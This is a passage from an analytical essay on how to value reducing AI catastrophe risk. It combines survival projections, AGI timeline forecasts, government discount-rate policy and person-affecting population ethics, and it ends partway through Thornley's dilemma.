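The UN projections already include some medical progress. In the 2019 edition, world life expectancy at birth rises from 72.3 years in the late 2010s to 79.4 in the early 2070s, and life expectancy at 65 rises from 17.0 to 20.3. An analyst who uses such projections should add only progress beyond what they already include.

Suppose that new treatments halve every death rate from 2031 onwards, fifteen years before a catastrophe in 2046. The share of today's people who die by 2046 falls from 17% to about 11%, and the survivors can expect to live longer. In the Japanese table, a man's yearly chance of dying doubles between 90 and 97, so halving it gives a 97-year-old the risk that a 90-year-old had before. If the average survivor gains about five years, the life-years at stake in 2046 rise by perhaps 15 to 20%, which is a modest change for such a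 large medical success.

A treatment that stopped ageing altogether would do much more. If it arrived in 2036, 92% of people alive today would still be alive to receive it. If their yearly risk of death then matched Bostrom's figure for healthy young adults, almost all of them would still be alive in 2046 and could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Each would then have about thirty times as many years of life to lose as the average person has now. This holds only if the treatment comes before the catastrophe and reaches people while they are still alive.

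Ordinary setbacks make little difference. Deaths in 2020 and 2021, the worst years of the COVID-19 pandemic, exceeded the 2019 level by about 17 million in total. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, which would change the figures in the first table by no more than a fraction of a percentage point.

### A risk spread over a century

Some estimates, like Lewis's, spread a risk evenly over a century. People alive today have 47 years left on average, so if a catastrophe happened at a random date in the next 100 years, an average of about 47% of them would still be alive. Those survivors would mostly be older than people are now, so the life-years at stake average only about 30% of today's total. Assuming that everyone survives with as many years left as they have now therefore overstates the benefit about twofold in lives and more than threefold in life-years.

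Assuming that people alive today will still be alive causes much less error over shorter periods. Jones considers a risk that arrives over the next two decades. If the risk is spread evenly, on average 92% of people alive today are still alive when it arrives, and about 80% of their life-years are left. These figures are almost the same as for a single catastrophe in year ten. Jones reduces the remaining years from 40 to 30, which allows for ageing but not for deaths. Over two decades, this omission is small.

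The risk from AI may not be spread evenly over the century. If most of it falls in the next twenty years, the survival figures for two decades are more relevant, even if the risk estimate is for "this century". If most of it falls after 2076, fewer than half of the people alive today will still be alive to benefit from reducing it.

### Forecasts of when AI arrives

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive span almost the whole range of the table. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. By October 2032, about 5% of the people alive in 2026 will have died, and together those people will have lived about 13% of the life-years they had left.

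The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The median forecast for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition in which a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. By 2050, about 21% of people alive today will have died, and the group as a whole will have lived 46% of its life-years. The experts also give about a one-in-five chance that most of the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Anyone alive today who survives until then would be in their mid-seventies or older.

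The two sources disagree partly because they define the target differently. A weakly general system might not be able to cause a global catastrophe, so 2028 may be too early for this purpose. But the Institute cautions elsewhere that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which is a reason to give the late dates less weight.

A catastrophe may also come years after AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2032 and the danger peaks immediately, the five-year row is close enough. If the danger grows over the following two decades, as AI systems take over more of the economy and the armed forces, the ten- and twenty-year rows fit better.

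Someone who is unsure about the date should average the share of life-years left at each possible date, rather than average the dates themselves. Suppose that 2031 and 2076 are equally likely. People alive today will have 90% of their life-years left at the early date and 19% at the late one, an average of about 54%. The share at the midpoint, late 2053, is only about 48%. Most of the average comes from the early date, and using only the midpoint leaves that out.

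### When the assumption is close enough

How far ahead one can make this assumption depends on what the analyst is counting. If every life is given the same fixed value, the assumption overstates the benefit by about 4% for a catastrophe in five years, 9% in ten and 21% in twenty. These percentages are larger than the shares of people who die in the meantime because they are relative to the number of survivors, which is smaller than today's population. For most purposes, a ten-year horizon is safe and a twenty-year one is tolerable.

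When counting life-years, the error is about 11% at five years and 26% at ten, so the assumption works only for a near danger. As the danger gets more distant, the assumption needs correcting for ageing before it needs correcting for deaths. If survivors would gain very long lives, the assumption has the same limits as when counting lives, provided the analyst uses the longer lifespan instead of today's 47 years.

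All these limits are for the whole world and should be shorter for a country like Japan. They do not apply to an open population, whose members need not be people alive today.

Assuming that everyone alive today will still be alive in fifty years overstates the number of lives at stake about twofold and the life-years about fivefold. A programme whose estimated benefits are 100 times its costs will still look worthwhile after correcting for this. The correction matters more when choosing between a programme against a risk in 2031 and one against a risk in 2076. If both would remove the same amount of risk per dollar, the choice can depend on how many people alive today will still be alive at each date and how many years they will have left.

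## Discounting money, lives and the chance of survival

A count of survivors measures a benefit at the date of the catastrophe, but governments and donors have to compare it with money they spend years or decades earlier. Most official discount rates combine several parts, some of which apply to money but not to lives. Another part adjusts for the chance of survival, which a survival curve already includes.

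### The parts of a discount rate

The British Treasury publishes the parts of its rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, set out the current formula, a version of the Ramsey rule, which economists named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + μg + L

Here ρ (rho) is pure time preference, which the Treasury puts at 0.5% a year. The growth rate of consumption per person, g, is 2% a year, and μ (mu), set at 1, measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. L is a 1% allowance for catastrophes. The sum is 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1%, or 3.5%.

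To illustrate the middle term, suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, so that people in 2046 are 49% richer than people in 2026. With μ at 1, the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to what a person already consumes, so a pound in 2046 does 1 ÷ 1.49, or 67%, as much good as a pound in 2026. Discounting at 2% a year for twenty years gives the same 67%. Freeman and Groom want to raise μ to 1.25, which would give a pound 2.4 times as much weight when it goes to someone with half the income.

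This reasoning doesn't apply to lives. A woman who is 49% richer in 2046 has no less reason to want to stay alive, and she can pay more for it. If the value of a statistical life grows in line with incomes, a life worth $10 million in 2026 will be worth $14.9 million in 2046, and discounting that at 2% brings it back to $10 million. The Treasury reaches the same result for health benefits by leaving out μg, so its health rate is 0.5% + 1%, or 1.5%.

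L is harder to interpret because, as Freeman and Groom describe current guidance, its 1% combines, in unspecified proportions, existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete. An analyst who uses a survival curve has to separate these risks.

| Part of the rate | Should it apply to lives saved at the catastrophe date? |
|---|---|
| Pure time preference | Only if one thinks that lateness in itself makes a benefit smaller |
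| Lower value of money to richer people | No, if the value of a life is fixed; yes, if it grows with income |
| Chance that something else ends the world first | Yes |
| Each person's own chance of dying first | No, because the survival curve already includes it |

Δ, the programme's cut in risk, is conditional on the world reaching the catastrophe date, so the expected benefit also depends on the chance that nothing else ends the world first. If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the chance of reaching 2046 is 98%. An analyst can multiply the benefit by 0.98 or add 0.1 percentage points to the discount rate, but doing both would count the same risk twice.

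### Subtracting the same deaths twice

People who plan for their own future do have reason to include their chance of dying. Cropper and Sussman (1990), in *Valuing Future Risks to Life*, work out how much a person would pay today to lower a risk of death many years ahead. In their basic model, people save through fair annuities, which pay only those who survive. If safe investments earn r and the chance of dying this year is D, survivors earn a higher return R, because they share what the dead leave behind:

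(1 + R) × (1 − D) = 1 + r

With r at 5% and D at 1%, a person in the model discounts a later cut in risk at a rate R of about 6.1%. For an 18-year-old white American man facing the death rates of the late 1970s, a benefit at 65 has a weight of 0.074. Interest at 5% alone would give it a weight of 0.101. The ratio of the first weight to the second, 0.73, is his chance of living to 65.

An analyst can correctly reach 0.074 either by discounting at a rate that includes mortality or by discounting at 5% and multiplying by the chance of survival. Multiplying 0.074 by the chance of survival gives 0.054, which counts the same deaths twice.

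In the running example, the programme saves 6.9 million of the people alive today if the catastrophe date is 2046. About 83% of today's people should still be alive then, which is equivalent to a steady death rate of 0.93% a year. The 6.9 million already accounts for these deaths, so an analyst who also adds 0.93 percentage points to the discount rate counts them twice and gets 5.7 million. For a catastrophe in 2076, the same double counting reduces 4 million lives to 1.9 million.

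The VSL covers all the years people have left, so it already reflects any discounting they apply to their own old age. An analyst who uses it should discount only from the catastrophe date back to the present. Someone who counts life-years must also decide whether to discount the years after that date. At 3% a year, the 35 years that an average survivor has left in 2046 count as about 21.5, even before discounting for the twenty years from 2026.

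Private discount rates can also be high for reasons unrelated to survival. When Cropper and Sussman assume that people can't borrow against later earnings, young people are short of cash, so an 18-year-old discounts at 12.4% a year, and the rate doesn't fall to 5% until about age 38. A government that copied young people's rate would be treating their shortage of cash as a reason to save fewer lives in the future. Experiments find even higher rates, averaging about 33% a year in a meta-analysis cited in *The Paradox of Doom*.

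### Four rates applied to the running example

The table shows how many millions of lives the programme saves, discounted to 2026. It accounts for deaths only through the number of survivors and leaves out the small chance that something else ends the world first.

| Discount rate | People alive today: 2036 | 2046 | 2076 | Everyone alive: 2036 | 2046 | 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10 |
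| 1.5% | 6.6 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 3% | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 7% | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.14 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Population growth raises the undiscounted benefit to everyone alive by only about 0.3% a year after 2036, so even a low discount rate makes the discounted benefit fall over time.

The programme is worth funding at any of these rates. In the worst case, with a 7% rate, a catastrophe in 2076 and only today's people counted, it costs about $74,000 per discounted life, which is under 1% of a $10 million VSL. The rate matters much more to a donor choosing between dangers. If we count only people alive today and don't discount, a programme against the 2076 danger has to reduce the risk by about twice as much as one against the 2036 danger to be equally good. With a 7% rate, it has to reduce the risk by nearly thirty times as much.

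### The postponement argument

One well-known argument holds that anyone who discounts costs must discount lives at the same rate. Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, showed that refusing to do so can make every life-saving programme look better if it starts later. With a 3% rate for money, the argument has four premises:

- A cost counts for 3% less with each year that passes before anyone pays it.
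- A life saved later counts for as much as a life saved now.
- The same sum saves as many lives later as it does now.
- The government can choose when to start, and picks the date with the lowest discounted cost per life.

A $10 billion programme that starts ten years late then costs the equivalent of $7.4 billion and saves the same number of lives. After another ten years, the cost falls to $5.5 billion. Waiting always lowers the cost per life, so the government never starts. Keeler and Cretin avoid this by giving up the second premise. If lives also lose 3% of their weight each year, a ten-year wait reduces both the cost and the benefit to 74% of their original value, so the government gains nothing by waiting.

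The third premise fails for a risk with a deadline. Money that arrives in 2047 cannot prevent a catastrophe in 2046, and money that arrives in 2045 may come too late for researchers to produce anything useful. Keeler and Cretin's result assumes that the ability to save lives does not diminish "too quickly". At a 3% rate, a loss of more than 3% a year is too quick. If $10 billion spent in 2026 would cut the 2046 risk by 0.1 percentage points, the same sum spent in 2036 must cut it by at least 0.074 points to be as good a buy.

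Discounting lives doesn't help the government decide whether to pay in 2026 or 2036. It saves the lives in 2046 either way, so the discount reduces the value of those lives equally under both options. Even if the government discounts lives at 3%, waiting still reduces the present value of the cost to 74% of what it would be in 2026. The reason not to wait is the loss of research time.

The postponement argument does apply when delaying the payment also delays the protection, for instance when a government can pay for protection in 2026 against that year's risk or for the same protection in 2036. But if only people alive today count, waiting looks better only up to a point. After ten years, 74% of the cost protects 92% of the people and 80% of their remaining life-years, so waiting looks slightly better on either measure. After fifty years, 23% of the cost protects only 19% of the life-years,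 so waiting looks worse even if those years aren't discounted.

The fourth premise can fail too. Cropper and Portney (1990), in *Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs*, consider an official who must spend a fixed budget today and can spend it only on saving lives. Because the official cannot put off the spending, giving future and present lives equal weight creates no paradox. Cropper and Portney think this describes many regulators fairly well.

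### Whether later lives should count for less

Cropper and Portney nevertheless find it hard to avoid discounting benefits to future generations when three conditions hold: money can compensate people for a higher risk of death, the resources for saving lives have other uses, and investment earns a positive return. A government could then spend $1 million on protecting people in 2076 or invest it for them. At a 3% annual return, they would inherit about $4.4 million. If they would prefer that money to the protection, buying the protection makes them worse off. This reasoning requires no pure time preference, and Cropper and Portney stress that it is compatible with caring equally about every generation. They also admit that the institutions needed to pass the money on may not exist.

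The argument is even harder to defend when the risk is extinction. An inheritance can compensate people for living with a slightly higher risk, and the risk in the running example is small. But if the catastrophe happens, nobody is left to spend the money, so the fund helps only if the protection turns out not to have been needed. The larger the risk, the less convincing money is as compensation.

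In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, Viscusi defends discounting on grounds of consistency, arguing that both a zero rate and a specially low rate for future generations produce contradictions. This is partly because it is often unclear whether a policy mainly benefits present or future generations. For example, a programme against a danger in 2046 would protect both people already alive and people not yet born. Using a separate rate for the second group would mean valuing two people differently even though the same act saves both on the same day.

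The usual objection to discounting is that it makes lives saved in the distant future count for very little. Sunstein and Rowell (2007) give the example of a life valued at $8 million and saved a hundred years from now. Saving it justifies spending $8 million today without discounting, but only $581 at a discount rate of 10% a year. They respond that regulators are discounting money, specifically the amounts people would pay to avoid a risk, and that what people today owe later generations is a separate question that changing the discount rate cannot resolve.

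Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit reject pure time preference in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). They argue that the usual reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty, growing wealth and the return on investment, only roughly track the passage of time, so we should count each one directly. They think time itself matters no more than distance in space. A 1% rate of pure time preference would imply that one death 2,000 years ago was worse than 400 million deaths today.

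John Broome's "Discounting the Future" (1994) distinguishes goods from well-being. An economy can turn a tonne of steel today into more than a tonne later, so later steel is cheaper, and a discount rate reflects that difference in price. But a year of life in 2076 benefits the person who lives it as much as a year of life does now. This distinction fits the treatment of the VSL above, in which the analyst discounts the money but lets the price of a life rise with income.

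Surveys give the pure discounters only limited support. Cropper and Portney cite a study in which 108 Stockholm students rated the seriousness of a leak of nuclear waste at various dates. About 30% didn't discount later leaks at all. The others rated a leak in the year 10,000 half as serious, on average, as one in 2100, which implies a discount rate below 0.01% a year. In another survey, which compared lives saved now with lives saved three to five years later, the average rates were between 4.5% and 12.8%. Cropper and Portney note that the respondents may have been thinking of risks to themselves, in which case their answers partly reflect their own mortality.

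The dispute over pure time preference matters little for people alive today. The Treasury's 0.5% annual rate reduces the value of a benefit by 10% if it arrives in 2046, 22% if it arrives in 2076, and 92% if it arrives in 500 years. The philosophers' objection therefore matters most to someone who values reducing extinction risk for the sake of people born centuries from now. Opportunity cost is a better reason to discount within a lifetime, but it applies to money. Applying the same rate to lives requires first giving them a monetary value that grows with income.

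### The rates that governments prescribe

In 2025 the United States went back to older, higher discount rates. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses Circular A-4 to tell federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version, now restored, prescribes rates of 3% and 7%, and agencies apply the same rates to health as to money. A November 2023 revision had lowered the central rate to 2% and, as *Circular A-4* (2025) explains, replaced the 7% rate with a different way of allowing for the return on capital.

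Executive Order 14192, quoted in the campaign group EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, OMB's director revoked the 2023 circular on federal spending programmes and reinstated the 1992 version, which has a standard discount rate of 7% (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

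The United Kingdom may be moving towards lower discount rates. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which accompanies the February 2026 edition of the government's appraisal manual, sets the general rate at 3.5% after inflation for the first thirty years. The rate then falls to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, according to HM Treasury's terms of reference for the 2026 review. Health benefits have a separate rate of 1.5%.

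Not every British body uses the health rate. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, an MP complained that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides whether the health service should pay for medicines, had applied 3.5% in a consultation on its methods. A minister later said, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, that the institute kept its existing approach after its 2022 review.

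In their report of 30 June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommend a single discount rate of 3% for the first thirty years, including for health. To compensate for losing the special health rate, departments would convert health benefits into money at a value that rises by default at about 2% a year. The net discount rate on lives saved in the future would then be about 1% a year, slightly lower than now. Freeman and Groom would also stop using the discount rate to allow for individual mortality, so anyone who works with a survival curve would no longer risk counting mortality twice.

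Freeman and Groom propose an exception that could cover AI safety. Projects that protect society from disaster, such as preparations for a pandemic, would be discounted at 1.5%, because their benefits come when people are poor and an extra pound does the most good. If the value of a life also rose by 2% a year, lives saved later would count for slightly more than lives saved now. This reasoning fits an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors in poverty. It applies less clearly to extinction, because there would be no survivors to help and the benefit of preventing it is almost entirely the lives saved. For the largest and most complex projects, Freeman and Groom would drop standard rates and analyse the effects on welfare directly.

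These recommendations come from outside the government and are not Treasury policy. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) contains them and the department's formal response.

The choice between national discount rates makes a large difference. For the same programme and a catastrophe in 2046, the British health rate gives 5.1 million discounted lives among people alive today, and the higher American rate gives 1.8 million.

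### Why a planner can leave out individual deaths

Freeman and Groom's advice to leave out individual mortality has a formal basis in *The Paradox of Doom*. Its authors, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, give each person a constant yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and give humanity a constant yearly chance M of extinction. They leave out every other reason for discounting. A selfish person then multiplies next year's consumption by

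(1 − M) × (1 − m)

A person's own future consumption is lost whether they die alone or along with everyone else, so both risks count towards the discount rate. If the annual chance of dying individually (m) is 1% and the annual chance that everyone dies (M) is 0.1%, the discount rate is about 1.1% a year, and consumption in twenty years has a weight of 0.80.

A planner who cares about the whole population also counts births. If the yearly birth rate is b, next year's consumption has a long-run weight of

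(1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

When births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m) × (1 + b) equals 1. Only 1 − M is left, so consumption in twenty years has a weight of 0.98. Some of the people who would have enjoyed it will have died, but others will have been born who can enjoy it, so only extinction could leave nobody to benefit.

The result holds for a planner who counts newborns. A planner who cares only about people alive today has to keep m, either in the discount rate or in the survival curve, because nobody replaces the dead in a closed cohort. The model also has an intermediate case, which assumes that evolution shaped people's preferences to favour their own genes. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth doesn't fully make up for one death, and part of m remains in the rate.

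Births currently outnumber deaths by about two to one, and the world's population is growing by roughly 0.8% a year. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would subtract that growth from the discount rate, because more people will be there to benefit later. With M at 0.1%, the rate becomes about −0.7%. A planner who cares about average welfare would ignore the growth and use 0.1%.

### Whether admitting the risk weakens the case for prevention

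Because M remains in the discount rate of both selfish people and planners, Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely should become more impatient. Impatient people invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction, so the danger grows. If M rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the weight on a benefit in twenty years falls from 0.98 to 0.82, and the weight on one in fifty years falls from 0.95 to 0.61.

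This is correct for most investments. A pension or a railway is worth less if the world may end before it pays off. But spending on prevention changes M itself, while the model treats M as fixed and includes no such spending. The claim about prevention is inferred from M's effect on the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for cases where people believe a measure would lower the risk, but this is the normal case, since nobody would pay for AI safety research without expecting it to do so.

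A constant-risk model can represent prevention as a cut in the yearly extinction risk. If people alive today face a constant 2.5% yearly risk of ordinary death and no risk of extinction, they will live another 40 years on average. Adding a 1% yearly extinction risk reduces this to 1 ÷ 0.035 = 28.6 years. A programme that permanently lowers the extinction risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, raises the average to 1 ÷ 0.034 = 29.4 years. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for humanity as a whole, assuming that nothing else would ever end it.

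| Yearly extinction risk | Years gained per person alive today | Years gained by humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 111 |
| 1% | 0.84 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 1.1 |

For people alive today, a higher extinction risk mostly strengthens the incentive to reduce it. The gain from the programme rises until the risk reaches about 2.6% a year, a rate that would give humanity roughly a three-in-four chance of dying out within fifty years. The paradox appears only above that rate, because people who are very likely to die soon anyway gain less from a slightly better chance of survival.

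For humanity as a whole, the paradox appears at every level of risk. Removing a tenth of a permanent danger extends humanity's expected survival only briefly if the danger is high, but by a very long time if it is low. This assumes that the yearly risk stays constant for ever. If the danger is concentrated in one period and humanity would be fairly safe afterwards, getting through that period is very valuable however large the risk is.

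The running example has that form, with a single danger in 2046. *The Paradox of Doom* shows that when people know the date of a possible extinction, the risk adds nothing to the discount rate for the years before that date. Learning that the danger is larger therefore doesn't reduce the weight of anything that happens up to 2046. Suppose a programme removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk turns out to be 10% instead of 1%, the programme cuts it by one percentage point instead of 0.1, and saves 69 million of the people alive today instead of 6.9 million.

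Uncertainty about the date brings back some of the extra discounting, but too little to reverse this result. Even if the yearly risk from other sources rose from 0.1% to 1% at the same time, the benefit in 2046 would lose about 17% of its value, while the larger cut would increase it tenfold.

Growiec and Prettner offer their mechanism as one explanation of why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. But they also observe that governments mostly behave as if the risk were close to zero. If so, impatience caused by the risk cannot explain much of today's low spending, because a danger makes people impatient only if they believe in it.

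## Person-affecting views and people not yet born

Person-affecting views give a benefit less weight because of who receives it, while discounting does so because the benefit comes late. These views differ on whether to count the 2.6 billion people who will be alive in 2046 but aren't born yet.

### Who counts at each date

Most person-affecting views treat some people as "extra" and hold that their welfare doesn't matter in the same way as everyone else's, as Elliott Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. On presentism, the extra people are those who don't exist yet, and on necessitarianism, they are those whose existence depends on the choice being made.

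Each view also needs a rule for bad lives. Symmetric versions ignore extra people whether they would be happy or miserable, which has a strange implication in one of Thornley's cases. Nikita prevents the creation of a huge number of extra people with awful lives by making people who already count slightly worse off. On a symmetric view she acts wrongly, because the misery she prevents doesn't count. Many philosophers therefore accept an asymmetry, on which an extra miserable life makes the world worse but an extra happy life doesn't make it better.

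*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* uses a bomb with a 1,000-year timer as a test case. Suppose someone buries the bomb in 2026, and burying it changes nothing until 3026, when the bomb kills everyone then alive.

| Catastrophe date | Victims who count on presentism | Victims who count on necessitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 7.7 billion | 9.0 billion |
| In 50 years | about 4 billion | about 10 billion |
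| In 150 years | none | everyone alive then |
| In 1,000 years | none | everyone alive then |

Presentism implies that burying the bomb harms nobody who matters. Under necessitarianism, all the bomb's victims matter, because they will exist whether or not it is there. The only people left out are those who would have been born after 3026 if the bomb had not gone off, and they matter too on an impersonal view.

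The asymmetry doesn't change the table as long as the victims' lives are good on balance. A girl born in 2040 who dies after six happy years still adds nothing to a presentist's total. But if survivors of the catastrophe have children who live in misery, a presentist who accepts the asymmetry has to count those children.

### Presentism as a rising discount rate

Since fewer of today's people are left at each later date, a presentist gives less weight to later catastrophes, just as someone with a positive discount rate does. The survival figures for people alive in 2026 imply these yearly rates:

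| Catastrophe date moves from | Rate when counting lives | Rate when counting life-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2036 | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 2036 to 2046 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 2046 to 2056 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 2056 to 2076 | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The presentist's discount rate rises because people alive today get older and a larger share of them dies each year. Official rates stay constant or, in Britain, fall over time. A constant rate never reduces a benefit to zero. At 3%, a life saved in 150 years still has about 1% of the weight of a life saved now, while a presentist gives it none. The presentist's rate depends on when the catastrophe would happen, not when the money is spent.

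Necessitarianism has no such built-in discount, as long as everyone alive at the catastrophe date would exist in any case.

### Policies that change who is born

The table assumes that the choice doesn't affect who is born, but almost any large policy does. Each child comes from a particular egg and sperm, so conceiving a little earlier or later would almost certainly produce a different child. A $10 billion safety programme gives people new jobs, moves some of them to other cities and changes when couples meet, and these changes then affect other people's lives. Following Parfit, *Infinite utility* (2021) concludes that any two futures eventually have no individuals in common. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) argues that our choices may also change which wild animals are born over the next century, while hardly changing how many there are at each level of welfare.

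This is a serious problem for necessitarianism. Nobody knows how fast a programme's effects would spread, but suppose they reach every family within two years. At about 134 million births a year, fewer than 300 million people born after 2026 would then exist with or without the programme. For a catastrophe in 2046, a strict necessitarian would count about 7.2 billion people instead of 9.5 billion, hardly more than a presentist would. In the bomb case, if digging the hole changes even a few conceptions, the victims in 3026 will be people who would never have existed otherwise, so a strict necessitarian also ignores them. A strict necessitarian would have to count them all only if she found the bomb shortly before it went off.

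One repair is to reason as if our acts did not change anyone's identity. *Infinite utility* calls this the No Difference View and attributes it to Parfit. The view treats "the person born at a given moment" as the same person in both futures. Wide person-affecting views do something similar by matching people with counterparts. They first match anyone who exists in both outcomes with themselves, then pair up people who aren't identical, usually as many as possible. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops a view of this kind to meet Parfit's challenges in population ethics.

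Either repair lets the necessitarian count all 9.5 billion people again, but weakens the original idea that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. The girl who dies in 2046 would not have lived longer under the other policy, because a different girl would have been born in her place. Thornley therefore finds wide views hard to reconcile with that idea unless existing can be better for a person than not existing.

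### The moving cohort

Presentism avoids this problem, since today's people already exist whatever anyone decides. Its difficulty is that the set of people who presently exist changes over time. Suppose a presentist donor in 2026 sets money aside to spend in 2036 on one of two programmes. Programme A would cut the risk of a catastrophe in 2046 by 0.1 percentage points, and Programme B would cut the risk of one in 2076 by 0.3 percentage points.

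About 1.3 billion children born between 2026 and 2036 should live to 2046, and most of them to 2076. They would have roughly 63 years of life left in 2046 and 36 in 2076.

| | Life-years saved, counting people alive in 2026 | Life-years saved, counting people alive in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 240 million | 320 million |
| Programme B | 215 million | 350 million |

In 2026 the donor plans to fund A. By 2036 the children exist, so a presentist has to count them, and B is now better. The donor switches to B without having learned anything new about AI or either programme, since the births were already predictable in 2026.

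A presentist might reply that the change is appropriate because new people bring new claims, much as a parent gains new duties when a child is born. But parents who expect a child usually start preparing months earlier, rather than planning as if the child will never matter and then changing the plan on the day of the birth.

The donor could instead lock the money into programme A in 2026. This prevents the revision, but it forces the donor in 2036 to do something that is then wrong under presentism. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes a more voluntary approach called resolute choice, in which people settle on a permissible long-term plan and keep to it even when they would otherwise have chosen differently. This has some appeal for someone who made a promise, but it's harder to see why 1.3 billion children should count for nothing in 2036 because a donor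 made a plan before they were born.

A more cautious donor would predict the revision and choose in 2026 only among plans that their later self won't change. If the donor strongly prefers A, that may mean paying for it immediately, even if investing the money for ten years first would have done more good. The donor then gives up some protection for people alive today to stop a later self with the same moral view from changing the plan.

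Necessitarians who use counterparts mostly avoid the problem, because they count the 1.3 billion from the start if about the same number of children will be born under both programmes. They still have to revise whom they count if a policy raises the birth rate, because they ignore the additional happy children when choosing the policy but count them fully in every choice made after they are born. People who hold an impersonal view never have to make this revision.

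### How much each death takes away

Counting life-years assumes that death harms a person to the extent that her life would have been better if she had not died then. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) describes this as the most widely accepted view of death. On McMahan's time-relative interest account, future years also count for less the weaker the person's psychological ties to her later self.

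A rough way to model the fading of these ties is the 2% discount for each further year of life that one of Lewis's readers suggested. Someone with e years left then has (1 − 1.02^(−e)) ÷ 0.02 weighted years to lose:

- 47 years, the average now, become 30.
- 35 years, the average for survivors in 2046, become 25.
- 18 years, the average for survivors in 2076, become 15.

If the catastrophe came in 2046 instead of now, the total at stake for people alive today would be about 69% as large on this account, compared with 61% in plain life-years. For 2076, the figures are 24% and 19%. The account therefore makes a presentist's discount slightly less steep, because it gives little weight to the distant years that survivors no longer have ahead of them when they are older.

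The tie that matters is between the person who dies in the catastrophe and the later selves she would have had, so it starts to fade at the date of the catastrophe. This fading gives no reason to discount for the twenty years between spending in 2026 and a catastrophe in 2046.

Babies and toddlers also count for less, because their ties to the adults they would become are weak. If every child under five had half the usual weight, the total for everyone alive in 2046 would fall by only 5 or 6%. Discounting has a much larger effect on very long lives. At 2% a year, 1,000 further years are worth no more than 50 undiscounted years, so a treatment that turned 35 remaining years into 1,000 would double what a survivor has to lose instead of multiplying it by nearly thirty. The 2% figure is a guess, and people who lived that long might stay more closely connected to their earlier selves.

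Both accounts compare a death with what would have happened otherwise, which is not always obvious. McMahan imagines a young woman who is killed when she absentmindedly steps in front of a bus. If she would otherwise have been injured in the same crash and died a few weeks later, her death seems to deprive her of almost nothing. He therefore compares her death with a world in which the crash never happens. Mogensen recommends the same approach for extinction. It works for judging how great a tragedy would be, but a donor needs a different comparison, because a safety programme that would only postpone an AI catastrophe by a month would give people only one more month of life.

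### Whether the asymmetry favours extinction

Preventing extinction allows billions more people to be born, and some of them will be miserable. If their misery counts and the others' happiness doesn't, it might seem better for the human race to end. Mogensen discusses a version of this argument by the philosopher Nils Holtug and rejects it because it assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall.

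Someone who accepts the asymmetry has independent reason to deny this. In the first of three outcomes, Afryea is the only person and has a welfare of 5. In the second, she still has 5 and Beom-seok has a life worth 1. In the third, both have 4. The third is better than the second, because the same two people have more welfare between them and share it equally. According to the asymmetry, adding Beom-seok's good life doesn't make the second outcome worse than the first. So the third can't be worse than the first either, even though Afryea has one unit less. Adding a supposedly neutral life has cancelled out her loss, and Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy. A large number of happy lives could cancel out some miserable ones in the same way, so the asymmetry alone doesn't make extinction desirable.

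Greedy neutrality can also cancel out benefits. By similar steps, a world where Afryea has 6 and Beom-seok has 1 turns out to be no better than one where Afryea lives alone with 5. A safety programme saves people who already exist and leads to the birth of many others. If those births can cancel the gain to existing people, a defender of the asymmetry can't be sure that the programme makes the world better. Presentism and necessitarianism avoid this result if they leave extra happy lives out of the comparison, as in the tables here.

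### Thornley's dilemma

A well-known objection to person-affecting views combines two claims that many of their supporters accept:

- One outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person.
- Existing can't be better for a person than not existing.

It follows that creating someone with a wonderful life is no better than creating someone else with a barely good one. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Some philosophers now accept the conclusion, and others have developed wide person-affecting views that avoid it. Thornley's dilemma is meant to challenge both groups. He argues against the principle that, other things being equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives.

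He begins with a choice between creating Amy with a welfare of 1 and creating Bobby with a welfare of 100. Narrow views permit either. Wide views require us to create Bobby. For narrow views, Thornley adds an option:

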